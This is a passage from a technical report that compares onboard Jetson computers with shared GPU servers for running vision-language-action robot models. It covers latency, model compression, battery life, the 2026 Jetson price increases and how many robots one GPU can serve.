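Thor takes 144 milliseconds to run π0.5, which is 2.7 times the 53-millisecond minimum that Jiang and colleagues calculated for π0, a model of similar size and design, on Thor. The tuned version of π0 on the RTX 4090 reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. With software that good, Thor would need roughly 63 to 72 milliseconds, about as long as the A100 took in the handover test. The A100 has even more room to improve, since its calculated minimum is 16 milliseconds.

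Other measurements show how much the software matters. *Optimizing π0.5 Vision–Language–Action Robotic Model*, by Said, Patel and colleagues, describes how engineers at the chip maker Intel timed the same model on rival boards. The table gives the times in milliseconds per chunk. The studies used different settings, so small differences mean little.

| Computer | Calculated minimum (π0) | Pohland and colleagues (π0.5) | Zhou and colleagues (π0) | Said and colleagues (π0.5) |
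|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 | 60 | – | – |
| RTX 4090 | 31 | – | 102; compiled 35 | – |
| Jetson Thor | 53 | 144 | 246; compiled 163 | 287 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | – | 440 | 921 | 1,034 |

On Thor, π0.5 took 144 milliseconds in one study and 287 in another that used slower software. Only the first result is within the 100 to 200 milliseconds that the handover task required. A robot builder who had tried just the slower software might have concluded that Thor was inadequate.

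Compiling the models, as in the "compiled" figures, is one way to close the gap. Researchers usually build these models in PyTorch, a programming framework that by default sends operations to the GPU one at a time, and each operation takes time to start. On Intel's chip, this start-up time is about 0.1 milliseconds. It adds up in the action part, which performs many small operations and repeats them in every denoising step. For example, each of the action part's 18 layers contains a block with three multiplications, so ten steps require 540 multiplications and about 56 milliseconds of start-up time. A compiler merges such operations into fewer, larger ones. Zhou and colleagues found that compiling made π0 2.9 times faster on the RTX 4090 but only 1.5 times faster on Thor.

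Said and colleagues reduced the time π0.5 takes to run from 555 to 172 milliseconds on a processor made for PCs. They merged operations and arranged the parameters in memory so that the chip could read them in order. They also processed the images from all three cameras together, so the chip reads the vision encoder's parameters once instead of three times. These changes leave the model's calculations essentially the same, so they should have little or no effect on accuracy. The optimised model succeeded in 90% of the simulated LIBERO tasks, but the paper gives no result for the original software for comparison.

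Intel sells this processor, so its comparison with Nvidia's boards needs some caution. With optimised software on all three and no power cap, the Intel chip was up to 1.5 times as fast as a 64 GB Orin and about 0.9 times as fast as Thor. If the Intel chip took 172 milliseconds in that comparison, the Orin needed roughly 260 and Thor about 155. An Orin at 260 milliseconds would still miss the range for the handover task, but by much less than at 440. The 30% success rate therefore partly reflects the Orin's software, and nobody has yet repeated the handover test with a well-tuned Orin.

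### Compressing the model and skipping work

Better software leaves the model alone. Other methods change what it computes and can make it less accurate.

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks OpenVLA's 7 billion parameters from 14 GB to 3.5 GB. When Zhou and colleagues tried this, the model's average success on LIBERO fell from 76.5 to 67.7%. Success on tasks that test knowledge of different objects fell from 88.4 to 64.0%, while success on the longest tasks hardly changed. The model ran only 14% faster. The method converts the parameters back to 16 bits before the arithmetic, which uses up part of the time saved on reading memory.

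They used the method's default settings and did not retrain the model, so 4-bit models can probably do better. Using 8 bits is safer. Said and colleagues halved the size of π0.5 that way and made it more than 30% faster, but they do not report a success rate for the 8-bit version.

Losses can also grow when engineers combine methods. Zhou and colleagues tested a cache that reuses results for parts of the image that have not changed, and speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next outputs and the large one checks them. The cache alone lowered OpenVLA's average success rate by 1.8 percentage points and speculative decoding alone lowered it by 1.4, but using both lowered it by 8 points and gave a speed-up of 29%.

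Cutting denoising steps saves the most time when a model uses many of them. Diffusion Policy, an older robot model with under a billion parameters, is slower than π0 because it takes 100 steps. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the results change little between steps in the middle of the process, so they computed only every fourth step there and reused the result in between. This cut the time from 378 to 200 milliseconds with no loss in average success on three groups of simulated tasks. Computing only every eighth step saved another 19 milliseconds but left average success 3.6 points below the original.

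π0 and π0.5 have fewer steps to skip. The same shortcut cut π0's time from 102 to 79 milliseconds in simulation and cost 0.6 points. On a real arm clearing a table, π0.5 went from 95 to 74 milliseconds while its success rate fell from 76 to 70%. In 50 attempts that is a difference of three, which could easily be chance.

Another method from the same study starts denoising before the language backbone has finished processing the newest images. The action part starts with the backbone's results for the previous images and switches to the new results partway through. With five of the ten steps on old results, a two-armed robot put a block in a bowl in 88% of attempts instead of 92%, and a cup in a bowl in 78% instead of 86%. With seven steps on old results, success fell to 50% for the block and 42% for the cup. The method made π0 32% faster on the RTX 4090 but only 4% faster on Thor, where the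 two parts of the model compete for the same limited hardware. A speed-up measured on a desktop GPU may therefore be much smaller on a robot's own computer.

Engineers can also skip some of a model's layers. ScaleVLA does well with half of its backbone's layers, so engineers can evidently train a good model using part of a larger one. Zhou and colleagues list several methods that skip layers in a finished model, but they did not measure how much those methods reduce accuracy.

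### Smaller models and cheaper chips

A builder can also start with a small model instead of shrinking a large one. In *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs*, Taherin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared five VLAs, including two of their own, on an AGX Orin and four data-centre GPUs. One of their models, QwenVLA, has 2.6 billion parameters and succeeded in 78.8% of LIBERO tasks, slightly more than the 76.5% of the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA. It needed 7.4 GB of memory, about half as much as OpenVLA.

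That comparison favors the small model, because OpenVLA generates its movements one number at a time. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the same size that outputs eight actions at once, reached 95.3%. QwenVLA generates actions the same way as OpenVLA-OFT but scored 16.5 points lower. Size may not be the only reason for the gap, since OpenVLA had also trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations before its final training on LIBERO.

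The way a model outputs its actions affected speed even more. On the Orin, OpenVLA produced 1.2 actions per second. A version of VOTE, the other model by Taherin and colleagues, also has 7 billion parameters but produced 55.6 actions per second, with a success rate of 94%. It outputs 16 actions in one run of about 0.29 seconds. (The paper prints 0.29 milliseconds, which does not match its count of actions per second.) An H100 ran the model 8.5 times faster than the Orin, while the V100, an older data-centre GPU, produced only 32.3 actions per second. These tests used one camera image, and the model would run more slowly on a robot with three cameras.

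Zhou and colleagues argue that builders should choose a chip of the right size for the job instead of the fastest one. They ran π0 on five chips with ordinary, uncompiled software and measured the energy each chip used for the same work.

| Chip | Memory | Time for one chunk | Price | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 102 ms | $3,500 | 2.4 kJ |
| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | 246 ms | $3,400 | 1.3 kJ |
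| Intel B60 Pro | 24 GB | 307 ms | $599 | 6.4 kJ |
| Huawei Ascend 310P | 48 GB | 818 ms | $1,030 | 2.6 kJ |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 921 ms | $1,999 | 1.9 kJ |

Thor is the best choice for a robot that runs on a battery, and the B60 is the best for a builder with little money. But the B60 and the RTX 4090 are graphics cards that need a PC, so they suit an arm bolted to a bench better than a robot that moves around. Compiling the model cut the delay on the Ascend to 350 milliseconds, which is still slow for a task like the tape handover. A cheap chip is suitable only if the task can tolerate the delay, and the builder has to test that on the robot.

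### Distilling large driving models

Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, to produce training material for a small one, the student. Developers run the teacher in a data centre during development and put only the student on the robot. Some of the largest recent examples are driving models, because a car has to react in a fraction of a second wherever it is.

Alpamayo 2 Super, which Nvidia released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters and needed about 76 GB of GPU memory on an H100, according to its model page (Nvidia, *Alpamayo 2 Super*, 2026). It writes out the reasons for its driving decisions before it outputs a path. For each token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read the 32-billion-parameter backbone from memory once, which would take almost a quarter of a second at Jetson Thor's memory bandwidth. A 20-token explanation would take nearly five seconds.

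The student, Alpamayo 2 Edge, followed in November and has about 2.65 billion parameters. Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that it takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to go from camera image to planned path on DRIVE AGX Thor, the version of Thor for cars. The teacher wrote explanations for recorded driving scenes and the student learned from them, according to *英伟达博客发声* (郑佳美, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. The student also learned to save time by skipping the explanation in routine traffic. Nvidia's instructions for installing the model in a car include reducing its parameters to 8 bits each.

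It is not clear how much driving ability the student lost. 郑佳美 reports that its predicted paths were off by an average of 0.52 metres over five seconds on a set of 1,392 scenes, counting the best of six predictions for each scene. The teacher's error was 0.911 metres, but over 6.4 seconds and on a different set of 1,434 difficult scenes, so the student's smaller error does not mean that it drives better. In simulation, the student drove an average of 15 kilometres between at-fault collisions or departures from the road. Nvidia gives the teacher's simulation result as a score on a different scale.

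The teacher may not be much better than smaller models. Nvidia reports a simulation score of 1.50 ± 0.13 for the teacher and 1.37 ± 0.10 for its predecessor, Alpamayo 1.5, which has 10 billion parameters, less than a third as many. The teacher's error in predicting paths was 0.911 metres, compared with 0.916 metres for Alpamayo 1.5.

An outside project compared Alpamayo 1.5 with a version that was 35% smaller. Its model page, *alpamayo distillation*, reports that both models passed 75% of 32 simulated scenarios. The smaller model's average score was 0.661, compared with 0.706 for the original, and it was at fault in four collisions (12.5% of scenarios) instead of three (9.4%). Each model drove each scenario only once, so the test is too small to show whether the smaller model is more dangerous.

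KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a much smaller driving model, with 68 million parameters, that scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in Nvidia's own simulator. Its developers trained it in less than a day on eight H100s. At 2 bytes per parameter, it takes up about 0.14 GB and would fit easily on the smallest Jetson board in the Microsoft study.

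## What does onboard computing cost in battery life and money?

Jetson Thor did as well as a data-centre GPU in the tape-handover test, so for tasks like that one, the arguments against carrying such a computer are battery drain, heat that the robot has to get rid of, and price. The price of Thor's developer kit rose by $2,000 in July 2026.

### Battery life

A simple formula gives a robot's running time:

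hours = battery energy ÷ (power for sensors and motors + power for computing).

Pohland and colleagues apply the formula to Stretch 3, the $25,000 wheeled robot with a gripper. Its batteries hold about 216 watt-hours (Wh), and its sensors and motors draw 30 watts (W). If a server did all the computing, the robot would need only a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer that draws about 6 W, to send and receive data. The robot would then draw 36 W in total and run for 216 ÷ 36 = 6 hours.

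The paper reports that the larger onboard GPUs drain the battery up to 160% faster. At that maximum, the robot draws 2.6 times as much power, about 94 W instead of 36 W, and runs for 2.3 hours, so the onboard computer shortens battery life by 62%. Sensors and motors use 30 W of the total, which leaves about 64 W for the computer. The paper also charts the same ratio as the battery life gained by offloading.

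A draw of 64 W is plausible for Thor, whose settings range from 40 to 130 W. The researchers found that it drew only slightly more than the AGX Orin, which has a maximum of 60 W according to Nvidia's *Jetson FAQ*. They measured both boards with a smart plug at the wall, so the readings include losses in the mains power supply that a battery-powered robot would not have.

The six-hour figure is a best case, because the Raspberry Pi only passes data along. A robot that keeps motor control, an emergency stop and a fallback for a lost connection on board may need a stronger computer, such as the 16 GB Jetson Orin NX, which Nvidia rates at 10 to 25 W. At 25 W, Stretch 3 would run for 3.9 hours, a gain of 70% instead of 160%. However, the researchers measured each job separately. A robot that updates its map while it moves its arms would draw more than 64 W, and offloading would save more.

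Mapping used the most power of the jobs measured, followed by π0.5, planning and navigation. It is also the easiest to move or postpone, since a map can be minutes old and doesn't need to change while the robot stands still. A builder could therefore save a lot of power by offloading mapping and keeping control of the arms onboard.

The TurtleBot's battery holds 26 Wh, so a 64 W computer alone would drain it in 24 minutes. The two SO-101 arms stand on a table and can plug into the wall, so battery life is no reason to offload their computing.

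A humanoid uses much more power to move than to run its computer. Suppose one has a 2,000 Wh battery and draws 400 W in motion, not counting its computer. These are round assumptions, not measurements of a particular robot. With a computer drawing 130 W, Nvidia's stated limit for Thor, the robot runs for 3.8 hours. With a 25 W computer, it runs for 4.7 hours, about a quarter longer.

The size of the battery does not affect the percentage gained. It depends only on the power saved and the power that the robot still uses:

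gain in running time = watts saved ÷ watts still used.

| Robot | Sensors and motors | Computer before and after | Running time before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch 3, all computing offloaded | 30 W | 64 W → 6 W | 2.3 h → 6.0 h | 160% |
| Stretch 3, some computing kept | 30 W | 64 W → 25 W | 2.3 h → 3.9 h | 70% |
| Humanoid, Thor at its limit | 400 W | 130 W → 25 W | 3.8 h → 4.7 h | 25% |
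| Humanoid, Thor at 64 W | 400 W | 64 W → 25 W | 4.3 h → 4.7 h | 9% |

The last row is probably closer to ordinary use than the one above it, since Thor drew about 64 W on the heaviest job that Pohland and colleagues measured. So the battery argument is strong for a small, slow robot and fairly weak for a walking humanoid. It is stronger for a humanoid standing at a workbench. If the rest of the robot needed only 150 W there, replacing a 130 W computer with a 25 W one would add 60% to its running time.

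The electricity is cheap, since a 64 W computer uses about half a kilowatt-hour in an eight-hour shift, but time spent charging can cost far more. Suppose a company wants ten Stretch robots working at any moment and a recharge takes two hours. It has to own 19 robots if each works 2.3 hours per charge, but only 14 if each works six hours. The five extra robots cost $125,000. For the humanoid with Thor at its limit, the same calculation gives 16 robots instead of 15. If staff can swap the batteries, most of this cost disappears for either robot.

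### Heat, weight and the radio

Nearly all the power a computer draws turns into heat, and much of the space in Thor's developer kit is for cooling. The kit measures 243 by 112 by 57 millimetres, about a litre and a half, and comes with a 140 W power supply, according to CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS* (2025). JetsonHacks (2025), a newsletter for Jetson developers, observed that the added fan seemed to double the width the computing module takes up.

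How much heat a cooler can remove depends on the temperature inside the robot as well as the size of the fan. Nvidia allows the AGX Orin to operate at up to 80°C, measured at the metal plate that carries heat away from the module. In a room at 25°C, the plate can be 55 degrees warmer than the air. Inside a closed torso full of motors, the air might reach 45°C, which leaves a difference of only 35 degrees. A cooler removes heat roughly in proportion to this difference, so one that can just handle 60 W in the room can handle about 38 W in the torso. The builder then has to fit a bigger cooler or run the computer at lower power, which slows the models down. Speeds measured in a cool laboratory may therefore not hold inside a working robot. Vents would help, but they are a problem for a robot that washes dishes or works in dust.

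A more power-hungry computer adds its own weight and also requires a larger battery if the robot is to run for as long as before. To work for six hours at 94 W, Stretch 3 would need about 560 Wh, or 350 Wh more than its battery holds. At 200 Wh per kilogram, a reasonable round figure for a battery pack, the extra capacity would weigh 1.7 kilograms. The humanoid would need about 2.5 kilograms more battery to run a 130 W computer instead of a 25 W one for 4.7 hours. Its existing battery would weigh 10 kilograms at the same energy density. Extra weight also makes the motors work harder, especially in a robot that walks, so both robots would need somewhat larger batteries than these figures suggest.

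Offloading also uses power, since the robot has to send camera images continuously while it works. Pohland and colleagues allow 6 W for the Raspberry Pi but do not say whether that includes the Wi-Fi adapter or 5G modem. If the radio took another 5 W, Stretch 3 would run for 5.3 hours instead of 6, still more than twice as long as with the onboard GPU. An extra 5 W would hardly affect a humanoid's battery life.

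Newer chips need less power for the same work. Nvidia announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2 in August 2026 and expects to start selling it in the first half of 2027. JetsonHacks (2026) reports from Nvidia's announcement that it uses 40% less power than the current Orin Nano at the same performance. But builders can also use greater efficiency to run larger models instead of saving power. Nvidia describes Thor as 3.5 times as energy-efficient as the AGX Orin, yet Thor's maximum power is more than twice as high.

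### The price increase of July 2026

In July 2026 Nvidia raised the prices of its Jetson computers by 33 to 101% without announcing it, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. The Thor developer kit went from $3,499 to $5,499 and the AGX Orin kit from $1,999 to $3,499.

Developer kits are for building and testing prototypes. A company that sells robots buys the bare module and adds its own circuit board and cooling. The table gives Nvidia's prices per module for orders of at least 1,000. The last column shows the price increase divided by the module's memory.

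| Module | Memory | Before | After | Increase | Increase per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor T5000 | 128 GB | $2,999 | $4,999 | 67% | $16 |
| Thor T4000 | 64 GB | $1,999 | $2,999 | 50% | $16 |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 | 88% | $22 |
| AGX Orin | 32 GB | $899 | $1,799 | 100% | $28 |
| Orin NX | 16 GB | $599 | $999 | 67% | $25 |
| Orin NX | 8 GB | $399 | $649 | 63% | $31 |
| Orin Nano | 8 GB | $299 | $399 | 33% | $13 |
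| Orin Nano | 4 GB | $199 | $349 | 75% | $38 |

The T5000 is the module in the Thor kit. Upgrading to it from the 32 GB AGX Orin, which was too slow for the handover test, used to cost $2,100 per robot and now costs $3,200. Zhou and colleagues compared chips at prices that are also out of date. At the new prices, following their advice to choose a chip no faster than the job requires saves more money.

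The new prices still applied in late August, when JetsonHacks pointed out that the 64 GB AGX Orin now cost the same as the T4000, a newer module with the same amount of memory. Nvidia's shop page, *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*, also lists the kit at $5,499. A small buyer's price can differ from the official one. In *There are 2 versions of T4000 and T5000 modules*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer found two part numbers for the T5000, one at $3,800 and the other at $5,300.

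The Orin Nano kit is a partial exception to the trend. It cost $499 when it came out in 2023, and Nvidia cut the price to $249 in December 2024. It now costs $399, which is still less than its original price.

### Did the memory shortage cause it?

Nvidia gave no reason for the increase. Most observers attribute it to the price of DRAM, the working memory in computers, which they say has risen because AI data centres are buying so much of it. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate from the research company Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. That implies an average price about four and a half times as high, although part of the rise may come from a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

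There is some direct evidence that memory prices affect Jetson products. In April 2026 Nvidia brought forward the end of sales for several older modules. Connect Tech, which builds computers around Jetson modules, told customers that Nvidia had cited the supply and price of the older modules' memory, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026). In July Nvidia itself recommended a coming module with less memory to "reduce costs amid high memory prices". Neither statement explains the price list, but both make the usual explanation more likely.

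The price list fits that explanation only roughly. Modules with more memory generally had larger increases in dollars, and both Thor modules rose by $16 per gigabyte. But the 4 GB Orin Nano rose by $150 and the 8 GB version by only $100, whereas a simple memory surcharge would have added more to the 8 GB version. Memory probably accounts for much of the increase, but Nvidia may also have raised its profit margin or tried to steer customers towards newer products. It is impossible to tell from the prices alone how much each contributed.

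If memory is the main cause, onboard computers are unlikely to become cheap again soon. The market researcher TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise by 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and then more slowly in each half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounding its quarterly forecasts for 2027 gives a further 8 to 31% rise over the year. Industry sources expect the biggest producers to deliver 30 to 50% less DRAM until about the middle of 2027, according to Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026). These forecasts are for DRAM in general and may not hold for the low-power type in Jetson boards.

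Servers need memory too, so the shortage favours offloading less clearly than the Jetson prices alone suggest. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's AI servers will in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027.

### Buying less memory

Builders can save money by using less memory. Nvidia reports that the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots, along with Connect Tech, cut their software's memory use by up to 15 GB and switched from the 64 GB AGX Orin to the 32 GB version. The smaller module was $700 cheaper before July and is $1,200 cheaper now. Switching would not have worked for the full set of models in the Microsoft study, which needed about 50 GB.

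Nvidia also plans to sell a smaller Thor module, the T3000, from the first quarter of 2027. It is about half the size of the T5000, uses about half the power, and has a quarter of the memory, 32 GB. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules* puts its maximum power at about 65 W. Nvidia has not announced a price.

According to Nvidia, the T3000 runs AI models about as fast as the T5000, even though it has only 42% of the compute speed. By the roofline model, this should hold for π0, because memory bandwidth limits π0 on Thor and the T3000 reads memory as fast as the T5000. Memory bandwidth is the limit below about 1,480 operations per byte on the T5000, and below about 620 on the T3000 because its compute is slower. The most demanding part of π0, its language backbone, performs 543, so all three parts stay below the threshold on either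 module. A model that processes many more tokens at once, such as DreamZero, would run slower on the T3000, and DreamZero would not fit in its 32 GB of memory anyway.

If the T3000 sells for much less than $4,999, it will weaken both the power and price arguments for offloading a VLA of π0's size. Builders can also consider other chip makers. In the robot developer forum thread *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, the original poster complains that the new prices put Jetson boards out of reach of students and hobbyists, and asks about alternatives from AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. The poster also says Jetson's advantage is its mature software, so switching would take engineering time.

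### The computer's share of a robot's price

A $5,499 developer kit adds proportionally more to the price of a cheap robot than to that of an expensive one. The next table adds one kit to the price of each robot and gives the kit's share of the total. The two humanoid prices are assumptions, chosen to represent a cheap model and an expensive one, and they exclude a computer.

| Robot | Price without the kit | Orin Nano kit, $399 | Thor kit before July, $3,499 | Thor kit now, $5,499 |
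|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two SO-101 arms | $600 | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| TurtleBot 4 | $2,000 | 17% | 64% | 73% |
| Cheap humanoid (assumed) | $20,000 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Stretch 3 | $25,000 | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| Expensive humanoid (assumed) | $100,000 | under 1% | 3% | 5% |

The Thor kit costs about nine times as much as the SO-101 arms. Few people would buy one just to run them, and a desktop PC or a server is the obvious choice for arms that never leave the table. For a $100,000 humanoid, the July 2026 price increase adds 2% to the cost, so a builder would be unlikely to redesign the robot to avoid it.

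The machines in between are the hard cases. A company that wants to sell a household robot for $20,000 cannot easily absorb another $2,000 per unit. The computer also makes up a larger share of the company's spending on parts than of the selling price, which has to cover assembly, support and profit too. Carmakers face the same problem with the computers in their vehicles. Morales (2026) reports in *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* that BYD raised the price of its driver assistance by 20%.

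The hourly cost of a module also depends on how much the robot works. Nvidia gives most Jetson modules an operating life of five years. Over that time, a $4,999 T5000 costs 50 cents per working hour in a robot that works 2,000 hours a year, up from 30 cents at the price before July. In a household robot that works one hour a day, the same module would be used for only about 1,800 hours, at $2.74 an hour.

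## When is a shared server cheaper than a computer in every robot?

A household robot that works one hour a day leaves its computer idle for the other 23, and even a busy robot uses its GPU only part of the time. A shared server can run other robots' models during those gaps. Whether that saves money depends mostly on how many robots one GPU can serve before they start waiting for it.

### Taking turns and batching

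In the Microsoft study, π0.5 needed about 60 milliseconds per action chunk on an A100. A robot that requests two chunks per second uses the GPU for 120 milliseconds of every second. Eight such robots could in principle share the GPU, but their requests sometimes arrive together, and the last robot in the queue then waits 480 milliseconds, longer than the Orin took in the handover test.

*Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), by Zhang, Ye and colleagues at X Square Robot, reports similar gaps in commercial use. The company's robots push parcels onto conveyor belts. In five recordings of robots that each had their own server program, a request was in progress only 45 to 53% of the time.

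Batching shortens the queue by processing requests from several robots together, so the GPU reads the model's parameters from memory once per pass instead of once per robot. By the roofline model, an A100 needs about 3 milliseconds to read π0's action part ten times, but only 1 millisecond of arithmetic per robot, so it can run this part for three robots in about the time it takes for one. Batching helps the language backbone much less, because the backbone needs 10 milliseconds of arithmetic per robot and only 2 milliseconds of reading, and batching does not reduce the arithmetic.

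Pohland and colleagues measured the effect on the A100. The last column compares a batch of four with the same four requests run one after another.

| Model | Job | One request | Four together | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Planning | 1,217 ms | 1,368 ms | 3.55 |
| π0.5 | Action generation | 63 ms | 158 ms | 1.60 |
| CLIP | Relating images to words | 76 ms | 263 ms | 1.16 |
| Depth Anything | Estimating depth | 72 ms | 273 ms | 1.06 |
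| SAM | Separating objects | 366 ms | 1,448 ms | 1.01 |

One A100 can answer four robots in 158 milliseconds, almost as fast as a Thor answers one (144 milliseconds). The planner gains the most from sharing a GPU because it rereads its parameters for every token it writes. The pure vision models gain almost nothing, probably because a single image already gives the GPU enough arithmetic to do. Offloading mapping saves a robot's battery power, but mapping for ten robots will take nearly ten times as much GPU time as mapping for one.

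Measured gains from batching on a VLA server fall well short of the almost proportional growth in output that Chiam and colleagues expect. A batch of four gave π0.5 a 1.6-fold speed-up, and a batch of 16 gave roughly 3- to 4-fold in tests by Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) in *ROSA*, a system from Nvidia and Stanford for serving models to robot factories.

Different jobs can also share a GPU, but they can slow each other down. When Pohland and colleagues let π0.5 and the mapping program share the A100 without limits, π0.5's running time rose 230% to about 200 milliseconds, which is slower than on a Thor. Reserving 90% of the GPU's processors for π0.5 reduced the slowdown to 3%, but mapping then took 261% longer per image. That is a reasonable trade if map updates aren't urgent. The fixed split also wastes capacity, because mapping cannot use the reserved processors even when π0.5 is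 idle.

### Robion

A GPU's arithmetic speed limits a VLA's vision and language stage, while memory bandwidth usually limits its action stage. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) describe Robion, a serving system they built at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems to run the two stages side by side. They tested it mainly on the RTX 6000 Pro, a professional graphics card with 96 GB of memory. With four π0 requests in a batch, the vision and language stage used 52% of the card's matrix-multiplication capacity and the action stage used 15%.

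In each step, Robion uses the GPU to run the vision and language stage for one batch of requests and, at the same time, the action stage for the previous batch. Without a limit, the first stage would occupy all 188 of the GPU's processor groups and delay the second. Robion therefore restricts the first stage, for example to 168 groups when each batch contains two requests. It finds the best restriction by timing every combination before the robots start work. If several models share the GPU, Robion next serves the one whose oldest request is closest to its deadline.

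In the tests, each simulated robot sent two requests per second. The deadline was the time a Thor takes to run the same model, 156 milliseconds for π0. A single card met at least 98% of deadlines for 18 robots using π0, and for about 20 robots on average across four VLAs. Running each request through both stages as one unit supported about two thirds as many robots. Four cards with eight models (four versions of π0 and four of a Xiaomi VLA) met 98% of deadlines for up to 64 robots.

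At that standard, a robot that sends two requests per second misses a deadline about once every 25 seconds. A miss does not necessarily stop the arm, because a π0 chunk can hold a second of motion. But the test used no physical robots, and the researchers calculated the Wi-Fi delay instead of measuring it, so the results do not show whether the robots would complete their tasks.

*MotionServe* (Wen, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) also saves memory, by storing one copy of the part that many versions of a VLA share and adding a small set of extra parameters for each task. For 96 versions, this cut parameter memory by 91 to 98%, and one H200 served 96 simulated robots, though some ran out of actions and had to pause. A larger batch uses the GPU more efficiently, but robots use up their remaining actions while it fills, so MotionServe bases the waiting time on the robot that will run out first.

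A server can also reduce the number of requests. *Kairos* (Dai, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and Microsoft, found that robots could often execute up to 2.8 times as many actions from a chunk without losing accuracy. For instance, an arm moving towards a can needs fewer updates than one grasping it. The study's system adjusts the number of actions as the task proceeds and gives priority to robots that have spent the largest share of their task waiting. At peak load, it shortened the average task by 32 to 67% compared with standard ways of scheduling requests.

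### How many robots per GPU?

The same GPU can serve one robot or more than thirty, depending on how long each robot can wait. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (He, 2026), a Huawei study, ran π0.5 for simulated robots on an H800, a relative of the H100. It counted how many robots the GPU could serve without letting them run out of actions more than 1% of the time. The GPU could serve one robot if it needed a new chunk every quarter of a second, eight at half a second, and all 32 in the test at one second. These results assume no network delay, but better software would probably increase the number of robots served at the two shorter intervals. One run took 160 milliseconds, compared with 63 on the older A100, and the H800 was idle for much of the action stage.

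Zhang and colleagues served 24 robots running π0.5 on one consumer graphics card with highly tuned 8-bit software. Their own version of Robion served 19, and vLLM-Omni, a general serving program, served 15. They required only that the median response arrive within 150 milliseconds, so up to half could arrive later.

| Source | GPU | Model | Robots per GPU | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adamopoulos and colleagues | RTX 6000 Pro | π0 | 18 | 98% of responses within 156 ms |
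| Zhang and colleagues | Consumer card | π0.5 | 24 | Median response under 150 ms |
| He | H800 | π0.5 | 1, 8 or at least 32 | New chunk every 0.25, 0.5 or 1 s |
| Jiang and colleagues | H200 | Four models per robot | 4 | 99% of action chunks within 200 ms |

The last row is low because each robot in the ROSA test also needed a planner, a safety checker and a model that judges whether the task is finished. Eight H200s served 32 such robots. Jiang and colleagues report that ROSA increased the fleet's output up to twelvefold, but the baseline system gave every robot a separate server GPU for each of its four models, so eight GPUs could serve only two robots. Because both systems ran on server GPUs, the result is little evidence about replacing onboard Thors.

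Beyond the limit, adding robots can reduce the total output. When the eight H200s were split equally among the four models and robots could send requests without limit, every action chunk for 32 robots arrived too late. He found a similar collapse with a planning model on four H800s. The planner keeps a growing record of each robot's task in memory, and the records no longer fitted when the number of robots rose from 20 to 32. The GPUs spent their time reprocessing old records, and output fell from 2.4 to 0.6 responses per second. Limiting the number of active tasks restored most of the lost output. An owner therefore has to buy enough GPUs for the busiest moment or make some robots wait before they start.

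Slow responses can cost far more than GPUs. When Zhang and colleagues delayed each action chunk by an extra 200 milliseconds, a robot handled 29.6% fewer parcels. To make up for such a loss, a company with 56 robots would need 24 more. The additional robots would cost $600,000 at $25,000 each, the price of a Stretch 3.

### A video model on one B300

Chiam and colleagues tried a much heavier model, DreamZero, on a B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre GPUs. The GPU served seven robots with a p99 latency of 1.16 seconds, meaning 99% of requests took no longer. Each run covers 1.6 seconds of motion, and no robot ran out of actions. The GPU handled one robot's request at a time because arithmetic limits DreamZero's speed, so batching would save no time. Serving all seven robots every 1.6 seconds leaves at most 0.23 seconds per run.

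The test assumed a 10-millisecond round trip, so the result applies to a GPU near the robots. The researchers reduced the model to 4-bit numbers and a single denoising step, without the retraining that its developers use for the single-step version. They did not check whether this version can still complete its tasks. If it needs more denoising steps, one B300 will serve fewer robots.

Chiam and colleagues also estimate when sharing uses less of the world's scarce chip production. Once a shared GPU serves more than about seven robots, it needs a smaller area of advanced chip per robot than a Thor. It needs less memory production per robot once it serves more than about five. DreamZero's seven robots are roughly at the break-even point for chip area and somewhat past it for memory. A VLA server with 20 robots per GPU would save much more of both.

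These estimates come from SemiAnalysis's own market models. Chip area is not an urgent problem for robot builders, because a million Thor-sized chips in 2030 would take only about 10,000 wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. The present memory shortage is a tighter constraint.

### What would 56 robots cost?

At seven robots per GPU, a server with eight B300s could run DreamZero for 56 robots. Putting a Thor in each robot instead would cost about $308,000 at the developer-kit price, so the complete server would break even at about $38,500 per GPU. If every robot still needs a $399 Orin Nano kit and the building needs $30,000 of network equipment, the break-even price drops to about $32,000 per GPU. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) says Nvidia charges tens of thousands of dollars per AI chip, so the chips alone could cost that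 much.

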